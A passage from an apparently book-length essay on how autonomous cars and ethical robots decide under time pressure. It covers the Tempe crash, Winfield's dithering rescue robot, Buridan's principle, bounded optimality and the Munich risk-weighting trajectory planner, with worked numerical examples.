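Suppose the 90 per cent reading takes a tenth of a second to process, and the car is at the last point where it could stop in time. If the shape is a person and the software brakes after the reading, the car hits that person at 22 kilometres an hour, which we can count as 20 points of harm. Waiting for the reading raises the expected harm to 6.9 points, so the software should brake at once. The break-even point is a delay that adds about 9 points of harm. Good's theorem still holds, since it covers only information that can be gathered without loss, but it no longer gives the designer a reason to use every input.

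The software could also brake immediately and release the brakes if the reading indicates a bag. If a brief touch of the brakes carries a penalty of one point, the expected penalty is about 4 points, lower than for either braking fully without the reading or waiting for it. The same approach could have helped in Tempe, where gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared from the first detection would have delayed the car by about a second, enough time for Herzberg to move more than a metre further at a normal walking pace. However, a car that did this for every uncertain object would be slow and might annoy or endanger the drivers behind it.

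Good's theorem also requires that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and then picks the best action given them. If either condition fails, information can do harm, even when it arrives instantly. Suppose the software's model sets the sensor's accuracy at 90 per cent, but the sensor misses half of all people pushing bicycles, and every person on this road is pushing one. The software still drives on after each reading of "bag". The real expected loss is 10.9 points, more than twice the loss from braking without the reading.

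*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) explains in general terms how more informative data can lead to worse decisions. For someone who always takes the best action given their beliefs, such data can't raise the expected loss. But other decision rules work badly for some beliefs, and better data may move the decision maker towards those beliefs. Incorrect inference can lead to the same failure, for example when the sensor that misses people with bicycles reports "bag" and the software lowers its estimate of the danger much more than it should.

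Agents can also lose the protection of Good's theorem if they cannot ignore what they learn. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage considered it almost obvious that an observation can't hurt, because "the person is free to ignore the observation". *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for an agent that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single number and must act on the signal. Uber's software used fixed rules rather than a range of probabilities, but it was in a similar position. Each new classification erased Herzberg's previous positions, and the software could not disregard the new label and keep the track.

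Knowing more can also leave someone worse off because of how other people react. Wheeler describes a game in which neither player knows which of two situations they are in, and each earns 2 points by playing well. If the second player finds out and the first knows this, the first changes strategy to protect itself, and the second earns at most 1.5 points. Good's theorem assumes that observing something doesn't change how anyone else behaves, which may not be true in traffic.

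A car generally should not ignore available information. Discarding the lidar would have made little sense after Tempe, and Uber instead changed its software to keep evidence that the old version had thrown away. An input is worth leaving out if processing it takes more time than its usefulness justifies, or if the software can't interpret it reliably. Designers can test for both problems before a car is on the road. They should also test sensing and prediction together, because the Tempe car detected an object for several seconds without predicting its path correctly. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) treats the traditional value of information as the value of perception combined with prediction.

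### Probabilities instead of known victims

Thought experiments about automated cars usually specify who will die after each choice. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that this misrepresents how such cars work. Their sensors have limited range and accuracy, other objects block the view, and the scene changes while the software processes a reading. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels two metres in the 100 milliseconds after a reading. Roff expected automated cars to use partially observable Markov decision processes, like the car approaching the parked van in the earlier example. Such software repeatedly updates its probabilities and chooses its next action, without being told who will die after each choice.

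A car that considers several possible labels for an object can behave differently from one that commits to a single label. Suppose an object beside the lane has a 50 per cent chance of being a vehicle, a 30 per cent chance of being a bicycle and a 20 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. The chance that it will move into the car's path is 2 per cent for a vehicle, 10 per cent for a bicycle and 60 per cent for a pedestrian. Software that uses only the most likely label would treat the object as a vehicle and calculate a 2 per cent risk, while software that uses all three would calculate 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 per cent. With the penalties from the earlier example, driving on scores 2 points in the first calculation and 16 in the second. Braking scores 5, so it is the better choice only in the second.

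The combined figure is also more stable. If a new reading makes "bicycle" slightly more likely than "vehicle", the most likely label changes but the total risk barely does. Considering the extra possibilities takes little computation here, only three multiplications and two additions. Planning a long series of actions takes far more. Roff notes that engineers then simplify the model or approximate the answer, and can no longer guarantee the best choice.

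The philosopher Patrick Lin defends the trolley problem as a way to test assumptions, such as whether the number of people harmed matters, and points out that a car's designers have time to get the answer right. Roff replies that a learning system can't discover the right answer to a dilemma from examples unless someone has already decided which answers are right. The two positions are partly compatible, since Lin's cases can help designers examine a value they intend to use even though a car will almost never face a choice with certain outcomes.

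Roff would rather people questioned the objectives that engineers give the software. The 5-point penalty for braking in the example above is one such objective. If the engineers had set that penalty at 20 points because passengers disliked sudden stops, the software would have driven on despite the 16 per cent risk.

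## A rescue robot that hesitated: deciding before a deadline

The software in Tempe ran out of time because it couldn't work out where Herzberg was going. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in which a small robot, A, received accurate positions for everything around it and still often acted too late. A's task was to drive to a goal on the far side of a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. There was a "hole" on the way, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. A second robot, H, stood in for a person. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it turned away from anything directly in front of it, so A could save H by getting in its way.

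### The control loop

A had an ordinary controller that could drive it without any ethics. A second program, the consequence engine, ran alongside the controller and influenced its choices. Every half second, the engine went through the same steps:

1. It took the current position and heading of each robot from a motion-tracking system.
2. It simulated about 30 moves that A could make next, following the robots for ten seconds in each simulation.
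3. It scored each move by its consequences for A and for the other robots.
4. It passed the scores to the controller, which picked the best move, and then it started again with fresh positions and no record of the previous choice.

The limit of 30 moves came from the simulator's speed, which was about 600 times faster than real time. In half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough for 30 moves of ten seconds each.

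Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified case, in which a robot and a human are both near a hole and the robot has four possible moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
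| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The human's safety has lexical priority over the robot's. The robot picks the move that is least dangerous for the human, unless the human is equally safe whatever it does, in which case it picks a move that is safe for itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, although two other moves would have kept the robot perfectly safe.

The working robot used additive weighting instead. One term in the sum drew A towards its goal, and a stronger term, which applied only when another robot was in danger, drew A towards that robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) note in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that suitable weights gave the sum the same effect as a strict priority, as in the medical example.

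### One robot in danger, then two

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, made H turn away and then continued to its goal, again in every run.

The researchers then added a third robot, H2. H and H2 started at the same distance from the hole and both drove towards it. Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. A saved both robots in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 (42 per cent). The same program had never failed when only one robot was in danger.

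Slow computation doesn't explain these failures. Winfield writes that A clearly had time to save one robot, and that the videos show it starting towards one and then turning to the other. In one run, A detected the danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. In between, the engine had time for nine complete rounds of simulation, each ending with a usable choice. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) attributes the dithering to A's ability to change its decision every half second.

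The slow refresh may even have helped. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. The engine then took half a second to update, which gave A a head start towards that robot. Winfield and colleagues credit this kind of luck for the successful rescues. A faster processor would have detected the second danger sooner and given A more chances to turn round.

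Adding up the scores may also have contributed. Winfield and colleagues describe A as trying to rescue both robots at once, and a summed score can reward that. Suppose A loses points equal to the square of its distance in metres from each robot in danger, and the two robots are one metre apart. Next to one of them, A loses 0 + 1 = 1 point. Halfway between them, it loses 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 points, so A scores better there even though it blocks neither robot.

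Limited computing did matter in one respect. The engine judged only single moves, so it couldn't compare plans such as "block H, then H2". With 30 choices at each of two steps, there were 900 plans, and simulating ten seconds of each would have taken 15 seconds, longer than A had.

Dennis and colleagues show that a robot that looks only one move ahead can apply its priorities correctly at every step and still fail to prevent harm. They rebuilt the engine with a strict priority order and tested it in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. Using a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events, the researchers proved that the engine never chose a move that left a human in the hole unless every other move would have done the same. Even so, the second human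 fell in with a probability of 72 per cent. While neither human was in danger yet, the robot moved to the far corner to get closer to its goal, because the engine could not foresee that the robot would soon be needed elsewhere. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second human.

### Buridan's principle

Philosophers have long told the story of Buridan's ass, which stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The ass is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned the story into a mathematical argument in *Buridan's Principle* (2012), first written in 1984. He argues that nobody can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a quantity that varies continuously.

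The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the position at time *t* of an ass that starts at *x*. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so *A<sub>t</sub>*(0) = 0 and *A<sub>t</sub>*(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the ass is a physical system whose position at time *t* depends continuously on where it started, so a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in that position. *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) therefore takes every value between 0 and 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. So for every time *t*, even one by which the ass will have starved, there are starting points from which it hasn't reached either bale.

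Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing without barriers and must choose whether to cross or wait. A driver who arrives early enough is on the far side when the train comes, and one who arrives after the train is still on the near side. If the car's position depends continuously on its arrival time, some arrival times in between leave it on the track when the train comes. Lamport expects such a driver to start across, hesitate and perhaps switch several times between the brake and the accelerator.

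Telling the driver to stop whenever the decision is too close doesn't remove the problem, because deciding whether it is too close is another choice based on a continuous quantity. Random disturbances don't remove it either. They make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but they can also push a falling ball back towards the edge.

The argument shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Suppose the bales are a metre apart and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every second. The ass reaches a bale in about nine seconds if it starts a millimetre off centre, and in about 19 if it starts a thousandth of a millimetre off. The share of starting points from which it is still undecided halves with each extra second, to about one in a thousand after ten seconds and one in a million after 20.

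Computer engineers face the same problem. A computer regularly checks whether a device, such as a keyboard, has sent a signal. If the signal arrives just as the computer checks, a wire may carry 2.5 volts when 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", and different circuits may read it differently. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Modern designs give the circuit a little more time to settle, for example by acting on the signal three instructions later. The chance that the circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with the waiting time, so engineers can make it much smaller than the chance of other faults. The two-second timer suggested earlier for the armed drone has a tiny chance of failing in the same way, because the drone's reasoning could finish at almost exactly the moment the timer runs out.

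Another solution is to make indecision harmless. Lamport describes a driver who is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and can pass it on either side. If the driver slows down in proportion to how directly the car is heading for the tree, the car stops before it can hit the tree. The driver may then take a long time to choose a side, but nobody gets hurt. Robot A could not do this, because H and H2 kept driving whatever it did.

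A failed in 14 of 33 runs. Its controller picked a move every half second without difficulty, but the engine then discarded the choice and compared the same two nearly equal options again. Buridan's principle doesn't explain why A failed so often. It implies that some starting positions would defeat any rescue robot, but these should be extremely rare in a well-designed one.

### Committing to a choice

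Giving A a memory seems the simplest remedy. In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) blame the indecision on A's lack of lasting memory, but they call sticking to the first decision "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this experiment. Over the 33 runs, A saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. If Winfield is right that A had time to save one robot in every run, sticking with its first choice until that robot was safe would have saved at least 33.

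Commitment is a disadvantage if the situation changes, as when H turns away on its own, or if the first reading was wrong. Starting afresh every half second also corrected errors in the simulation as A got closer to H. A could keep most of that benefit by committing to which robot it would save while continuing to recalculate the route.

A designer could also let A switch only for a large enough gain. Suppose A scores both rescues out of 100 and switches only if the other rescue leads by more than 10 points. Fluctuations of two or three points would then have no effect. After a switch, the difference would have to change by more than 20 points before A switched back. The drawback is that A may continue with a rescue that is up to 10 points worse. Somebody has to justify setting the threshold at 10.

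The researchers could have given A a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they deliberately left it out because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule. A single coin toss would have ended the dithering, provided A stored the result. If A tossed the coin again every half second, it would dither even more.

Committing to a choice can also go wrong when others are choosing at the same time. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports five runs in which two robots with consequence engines drove towards each other, each predicting that the other would go straight on. In four runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned at once into each other's path and did a brief "dance", like two people in a corridor, before getting past. If both had committed to that first turn, they might have collided. A convention such as always passing on the right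 would have served them better.

### Stopping the search early

A's engine passed its scores on only after simulating every move. An anytime algorithm instead has a usable answer early and keeps improving it until it is interrupted. The computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988, in work on planning under time limits. An anytime version of A's engine would store the best move found so far and have its first answer after about 17 milliseconds. That answer might be poor, so the order in which the engine tries the moves would matter. The method also doesn't prevent dithering, since each improvement can reverse the previous answer.

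An anytime algorithm still needs a rule for when to stop if no deadline interrupts it. Suppose the quality of each option is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the delay from examining each option lowers the score by 0.01. The best of *n* options has an expected quality of *n*/(*n* + 1). Examining one more adds an average of 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which outweighs the delay only up to the ninth option. A program that always examines nine options scores 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 on average, while one that examines all 30 scores only 0.67.

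Satisficing does better still in this example. If the best option so far has quality *b*, examining one more improves it by (1 − *b*)<sup>2</sup>/2 on average. That exceeds the 0.01 lost to delay only while *b* is below about 0.86, so the program should take the first option that reaches 0.86. On average it examines seven options and ends up with 0.86 after subtracting the loss from delay. Simon's advice to look for a good option instead of the best one is therefore the best possible policy here, once delay is counted. But to calculate the right threshold, the designer must know how good the options tend to be and how much is lost to delay.

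Setting the threshold in A's dilemma also involves a moral choice. If a move counts as good enough only when nobody falls into the hole, A may find no such move and keep searching until it is too late. If saving one robot is enough, A will act quickly but may miss a chance to save both.

The third algorithm in Stenseke and Balkenius's simulation, described earlier, used satisficing: it repeated any action it already knew to have a positive result. This was much faster than searching all the stored values, but the result could be satisfactory rather than the best available. With five actions per situation and all values from −40 to +40 equally likely, the first positive action would be worth about 20 on average and the best of the five about 27.

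### Preparing rules and choosing cues

Stored rules avoided that loss of quality and took one twentieth as many program steps as the full search. The full search checks every action each time, while the rule goes straight to one, so the difference would be larger with more actions per situation and small with only two.

The algorithm also never re-examined a saved rule, so it would have kept repeating an action even after its consequences became terrible. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend learning by trying every action only where no action has a devastating result. They leave open how to compare the drawbacks of learning with those of working out each decision when it arises.

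A stored rule such as "if two robots are in equal danger, block the one on the left" would have taken A a single comparison. The designer would have to decide in advance that it is acceptable to choose between two lives by left and right. A would also have to recognise when the danger is equal, so it could still hesitate in a small range of cases near the boundary between equal and unequal danger, as Lamport's argument implies.

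Designers can also simplify a decision by using simpler weights or fewer cues. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up sensible cues with equal weights often predicts outcomes such as students' grades better than experts do. Equal weights also gave the right answer in most of the cases that Alcaraz and colleagues generated. With equal weights, the designer doesn't have to estimate each weight, but somebody still has to pick the right cues, and the program still has to add them all up.

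The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer took the idea further in *Moral Satisficing* (2010), arguing that much moral behaviour follows simple rules that use very little information, such as accepting the default or doing what one's group does. He thinks simple rules can work better than complicated ones when the future is uncertain, partly because a complicated rule can fit accidents of past cases that won't recur. The results depend heavily on the surroundings, so going along with the group can lead someone to help a neighbour in one place and join in persecution in another.

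Robot A dithered because the two rescues scored almost the same. According to Dennis and colleagues, its score combined only four things: the distance to its goal, danger to itself, danger to the other robots and its distance from them. Fewer cues would not have helped, but an additional one, such as which robot it was already moving towards, would have broken the tie. This counts against the four-step argument, since a machine with too few considerations can also fail to act in time.

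### The best program instead of the best choice

Each of these remedies gives up something, so a designer needs a way to compare them. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Their paper gives a precise definition of bounded optimality, which judges a machine's program instead of its single actions. Let *L<sub>M</sub>* be the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the value that program *l* achieves on average in the environments *E* where the machine will operate. The bounded-optimal program is

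*l*\* = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L<sub>M</sub>*</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

which means the program in the set with the highest value.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters by address. A more elaborate program might read handwriting more accurately but finish after the letter should have gone into a bin. The best program achieves the most given the machine's actual processor and the rate at which letters arrive.

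Under this definition, the best is always attainable in principle, because only finitely many programs fit in a machine's limited memory and at least one of them must score as high as any other. This is compatible with Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible. A bounded-optimal program only has to do as well on average as any program on that machine can, so it may still make a bad choice in a particular case.

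In A's dilemma, the original program has a value of 22/33, or about 0.67 robots saved per run, and a program with commitment would have a value of at least 1. A designer would also need to test both programs with one robot in danger, with robots that change direction and with faulty readings, then weight the results by how often each situation is likely to occur. If those estimates are wrong, the chosen program may be optimal for conditions the robot never operates in. The definition also takes the measure of value as given, so it can't be used to decide whether saving two robots is twice as good as saving one.

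Because the best program may be very hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a processor faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original processor, even on very demanding tasks. This standard makes an unknown deadline manageable. If a planner works well only when its running time is set in advance, a designer can run it for 1 millisecond, then 2, then 4, then 8, and always keep the last finished plan. If the deadline comes just before 15 milliseconds, the 8-millisecond run is incomplete, but the 4-millisecond plan is ready. In general, the last finished run takes at least about a quarter of the available time, so a processor four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

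Bounded optimality also avoids a regress. Before a machine spends another tenth of a second thinking, it could estimate whether the extra thought is worth the delay. That estimate takes time too, so the machine could first estimate whether to make the estimate, and so on. A program can skip these estimates and still be bounded optimal. It may stop after half a second, and if no other program for that machine achieves better results, the fixed limit needs no further justification. The designers still have to decide how long to spend comparing programs, but they do this before the robot has to rescue anyone.

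### People in a hurry

Time pressure affects people's moral choices too. In a virtual-reality experiment at Osnabrück University, republished in SIDO Lyon's *VR for Assessing Ethical Decisions in Traffic* (2018), participants in a virtual car had to choose which of two obstacles to hit, one in each lane. The obstacles were objects, animals or people. Participants had either one second to decide or four, which the researchers considered fairly relaxed. A simple model that gave each kind of obstacle a single value described the choices well, but people chose less consistently with only one second.

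The researchers take this as an argument for letting algorithms make such decisions. It supports deciding in advance, but not any particular decision, because a program can be consistent and still wrong. Robot A also shows that an algorithm can be inconsistent. Some of the participants' inconsistency may have come from misjudging an obstacle or steering too late, which would reveal little about their moral views.

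Time pressure can also push choices in a particular direction. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States whether an automated car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Of those given five seconds to answer, 21.5 per cent chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those given 30 seconds. The hurried answers were further from an even split, whereas more random errors alone should have moved them closer to it.

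The comparison is weaker because Frank and colleagues excluded 198 of the 807 participants, including everyone in the 30-second group who answered in under seven seconds. The two groups may therefore differ partly because people who naturally answer slowly have different views. However, they found the same shift in further studies, and the Osnabrück researchers cite an earlier experiment that points to a similar effect. When the two principles clashed sharply, people in that experiment who had to answer within eight seconds were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several than people who first had to think for three minutes.

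A designer who wants a car to copy human choices has to decide how much time people get to make those choices. Based on Frank and colleagues' figures, a car trained on the five-second answers would protect pedestrians more often than one trained on the 30-second answers.

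## A car planner that weighs risk to each road user

A designer who doesn't want a car to copy people's hurried choices can write moral principles into its path-planning software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version 2023) describes such a planner from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The planner applies its principles all the time, not only in emergencies, because even a car's position in its lane affects how risk is distributed. When a car drives between a lorry and a cyclist, for example, moving closer to the lorry puts the car's passengers at more risk, while moving away from it endangers the cyclist. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger took weights for the principles from a survey and tested the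 planner further.

### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

The planner goes through four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates a set of trajectories for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each would bring to each road user. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed at every point along it.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
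3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that contains any.
4. It starts to carry out the trajectory with the lowest cost.

The trajectories differ only in the car's final sideways position and speed, and smooth curves determine its motion in between. Five positions and five speeds would give 25 trajectories, compared with the 95 trillion two-second plans in the pallet example.

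A neural network predicts where the other road users will be at each tenth of a second, with a margin of uncertainty around each position. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability *p* that the car will hit each road user. The planner doesn't allow for errors in detecting or locating people.

The planner also estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person involved, which depends mainly on how abruptly it would change that person's speed. If road users A and B have masses *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> and speeds *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub>, and collide at an angle *α*, the change for A is

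Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + *v*<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos *α*).

If a car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 10 metres a second hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kilograms, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres a second and the car's by less than 0.5. A second formula turns this change into a harm score *H* between 0 and 1:

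*H* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub></sup>).

The researchers estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The score is the probability of a serious injury, and *c*<sub>area</sub> accounts for which part of a vehicle the collision affects. Property damage doesn't count, nor does anyone's age or gender.

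Risk is the estimated probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, *R* = *p* × *H*. A 2 per cent chance of a collision with a harm score of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.01. For each person, the planner keeps only the highest risk at any moment of the trajectory. This approximation can understate the danger if a cyclist could be hit at several moments for separate reasons.

### Several principles in one sum

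With a risk for each of *n* people, the planner calculates the risk part of a trajectory's cost by additive weighting:

*J*<sub>Risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − (*w*<sub>B</sub>/*n*)*J*<sub>R</sub>

- *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, which the researchers call the Bayes principle.
- *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between two people, for the equality principle.
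- *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a fixed power. This is the maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever could end up worst off.
- *J*<sub>R</sub> is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

If a cyclist runs a red light and the designers set her responsibility at 0.5, the average counts only half of her risk. Responsibility must stay below 1, so any risk to her still counts against a plan. But if she swerved to avoid a vehicle that the car's sensors can't see, she loses protection even though she behaved correctly.

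A simpler cost shows how weights decide between trajectories. Suppose trajectory A puts risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 on three people, and trajectory B puts 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 on them. A has a total risk of 0.30 and B only 0.24, but the highest individual risk is 0.10 under A and 0.20 under B. If the cost is *w*<sub>1</sub> times the total plus *w*<sub>2</sub> times the highest risk, B wins when

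0.24*w*<sub>1</sub> + 0.20*w*<sub>2</sub> < 0.30*w*<sub>1</sub> + 0.10*w*<sub>2</sub>,

which means when *w*<sub>2</sub> is less than 0.6 of *w*<sub>1</sub>. With weights of 1 and 0.5 the car takes B, and with 1 and 0.7 it takes A. The estimates of risk are the same in both cases.

The planner's own formula can behave less predictably. Geisslinger's survey put the weights at 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the greatest harm. If the greatest possible harm is the same on both trajectories and nobody is responsible, the other two terms add up to 0.053 for A and 0.057 for B, so the car takes A. If the sensors then pick up a fourth person, whom neither trajectory endangers, the risk on A is no longer equal for everyone, because three people bear a risk and one doesn't. The totals become 0.046 for A and 0.044 for B, so the car takes B. An egalitarian might accept this, since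 the inequality with the fourth person is real. But it is odd that someone standing safely nearby should affect what happens to the three people in danger, and better sensors would make such reversals more common.

### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner with no risk term. In this first test, the principles had equal weights. The ethical planner reduced the risks to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, while its own car faced risks similar to those under the selfish planner.

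Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and tried each principle alone. The table gives harm scores summed over all simulated collisions.

| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
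| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The survey weights cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner. Some of that harm shifted to the car's own passengers and about twice as much to people in other vehicles, so total harm fell by only 2 per cent. Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half the harm of the standard one, because a car that avoids collisions to protect its own passengers also protects the people it would have hit.

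Combining the principles gave about the same results as using average risk alone. It lowered the harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 and raised the total harm by 0.31, but there were so few collisions that these differences could be due to chance. Two of the principles did badly by themselves. Equality can favour a trajectory that is equally dangerous for everyone over one that is nearly safe for everyone. Minimising the greatest harm ignores probability, so the car may accept a likely collision to avoid a slightly worse one that will almost certainly never happen.

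The simulation limits what these figures show about real roads. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, even when they were about to hit it from behind, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the tests. The scenarios were also much harder than normal driving. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved between 36 and 50 per cent of them. TUM (2023) announced in February 2023 that it would test the software on public roads with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

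### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights open because they thought a social consensus should determine them. The survey was a first attempt at this, and asked nine questions about two unnamed people, each with a probability of a collision and a harm score. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second person safe. Option B gives the first a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both. The difference in risk between the two people is 0.4 smaller in B, but the greatest possible harm is 0.4 lower in A. Someone who picks A therefore gives more weight to limiting the greatest harm than to equality.

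Geisslinger excluded participants who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of the 273. About 81 per cent of them gave answers that some set of weights could reproduce without contradiction, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers, so additive weighting fitted most people's choices between these abstract options. But participants disagreed widely about the weights, and the weight for greatest harm varied by about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger used the averages, which he acknowledges are a compromise and not a consensus. Most participants were men in their twenties, and most were German.

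The weights also probably don't mean the same thing on the road. The survey question uses harms of 0.6 and 1.0 unchanged, a difference of 0.4. The planner raises the greatest harm to a power to bring it closer in size to the much smaller risk figures. With a power of 10, for instance, 0.6 would become 0.006 and 1.0 would stay the same, so the difference would be 0.994. A weight that expressed a participant's priorities in the survey would therefore exaggerate them in the planner. The survey also used probabilities such as 20 and 80 per cent, whereas the average risk to the car's own passengers in the simulation was about 3 in 100,000.

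The public was never asked about another of the planner's weights. The planner adds the risk cost to costs for driving at the wrong speed and for straying from the planned route, and this weight determines how much danger is acceptable for the sake of arriving on time. Geisslinger set it by trial and error while building the standard planner. It probably matters more to pedestrians than the balance between equality and greatest harm.

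Geisslinger notes that the number of survey questions needed to keep the weights equally precise grows exponentially with the number of principles. He suggests examining some principles separately, which would reduce the number of questions in the same way as assuming that moral features don't interact.

### A compromise that no weights can select

Suppose a car has three possible trajectories. The first has a risk score of 0 for the cyclist and 10 for the passenger, the second has 10 for the cyclist and 0 for the passenger, and the third has 6 for each. If the cyclist's score has a weight of *w* and the passenger's a weight of 1 − *w*, the weighted totals are 10(1 − *w*), 10*w* and 6. The first two totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or less. No choice of weights therefore gives the third trajectory the lowest total, and adjusting them only switches the car between the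 first two.

This is true of every weighted sum, however many costs it combines. A compromise can win only if no mixture of the extremes is better on every cost. If the third trajectory had a cost of 4 points for each person, it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

Squaring the costs before adding them gives 100, 100 and 72 with equal weights, so the compromise wins. Minimising the larger of the two costs also selects it. The Munich planner uses a third solution, an equality term. The average costs are 5, 5 and 6, and the differences between the two people are 10, 10 and 0, so the compromise wins on these two terms as long as equality has more than a tenth of the weight of average risk. But the planner then adds up the costs of its principles, which has the same limit, so a trajectory that does moderately well on every principle may lose under all possible weights.

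Someone who thinks only the total burden matters should reject the compromise, because its total is 12 points, compared with 10 for the extremes. The limit is a problem for a designer who thinks a burden on one person is worse than the same burden shared, and who expects to express this by adjusting the weights.

### Ranking people instead of weighing them

Lexical priority replaces weights with a ranking. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a 2020 controller by Wang and colleagues that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. The designer has to supply only the ranking, which is easier to explain to the public than a weight of 0.53.

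The drawback of a strict ranking is that risks to people lower in it hardly ever affect the choice, because estimated risks to those above them are almost never exactly equal. Suppose pedestrians rank above passengers. One trajectory gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.0100 and a passenger a risk of 0.30, while another gives them 0.0101 and 0.01. A strict ranking selects the first, which lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.0001, probably less than the error in the estimate, but makes the passenger's risk thirty times as high. It doesn't select the even compromise from the previous example either, since one of the extremes is always best for whoever ranks first.

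A designer could treat risks as equal if they are close enough. That can produce circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A), like those of the kidney interviewee who ignored differences of up to five years. Rounding the risks avoids this, but then a tiny change in risk across a rounding boundary can reverse the decision.

The Munich planner uses lexical priority in its second step, where it does less damage. There are only four levels, so many trajectories tie, and the weighted cost can choose between them. Any valid trajectory ranks above any that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, however slow or uncomfortable the valid one is. If none is valid, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone. In one simulation, a car overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic. When the maximum acceptable risk was set to one in ten million, the car stayed behind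 the scooter.

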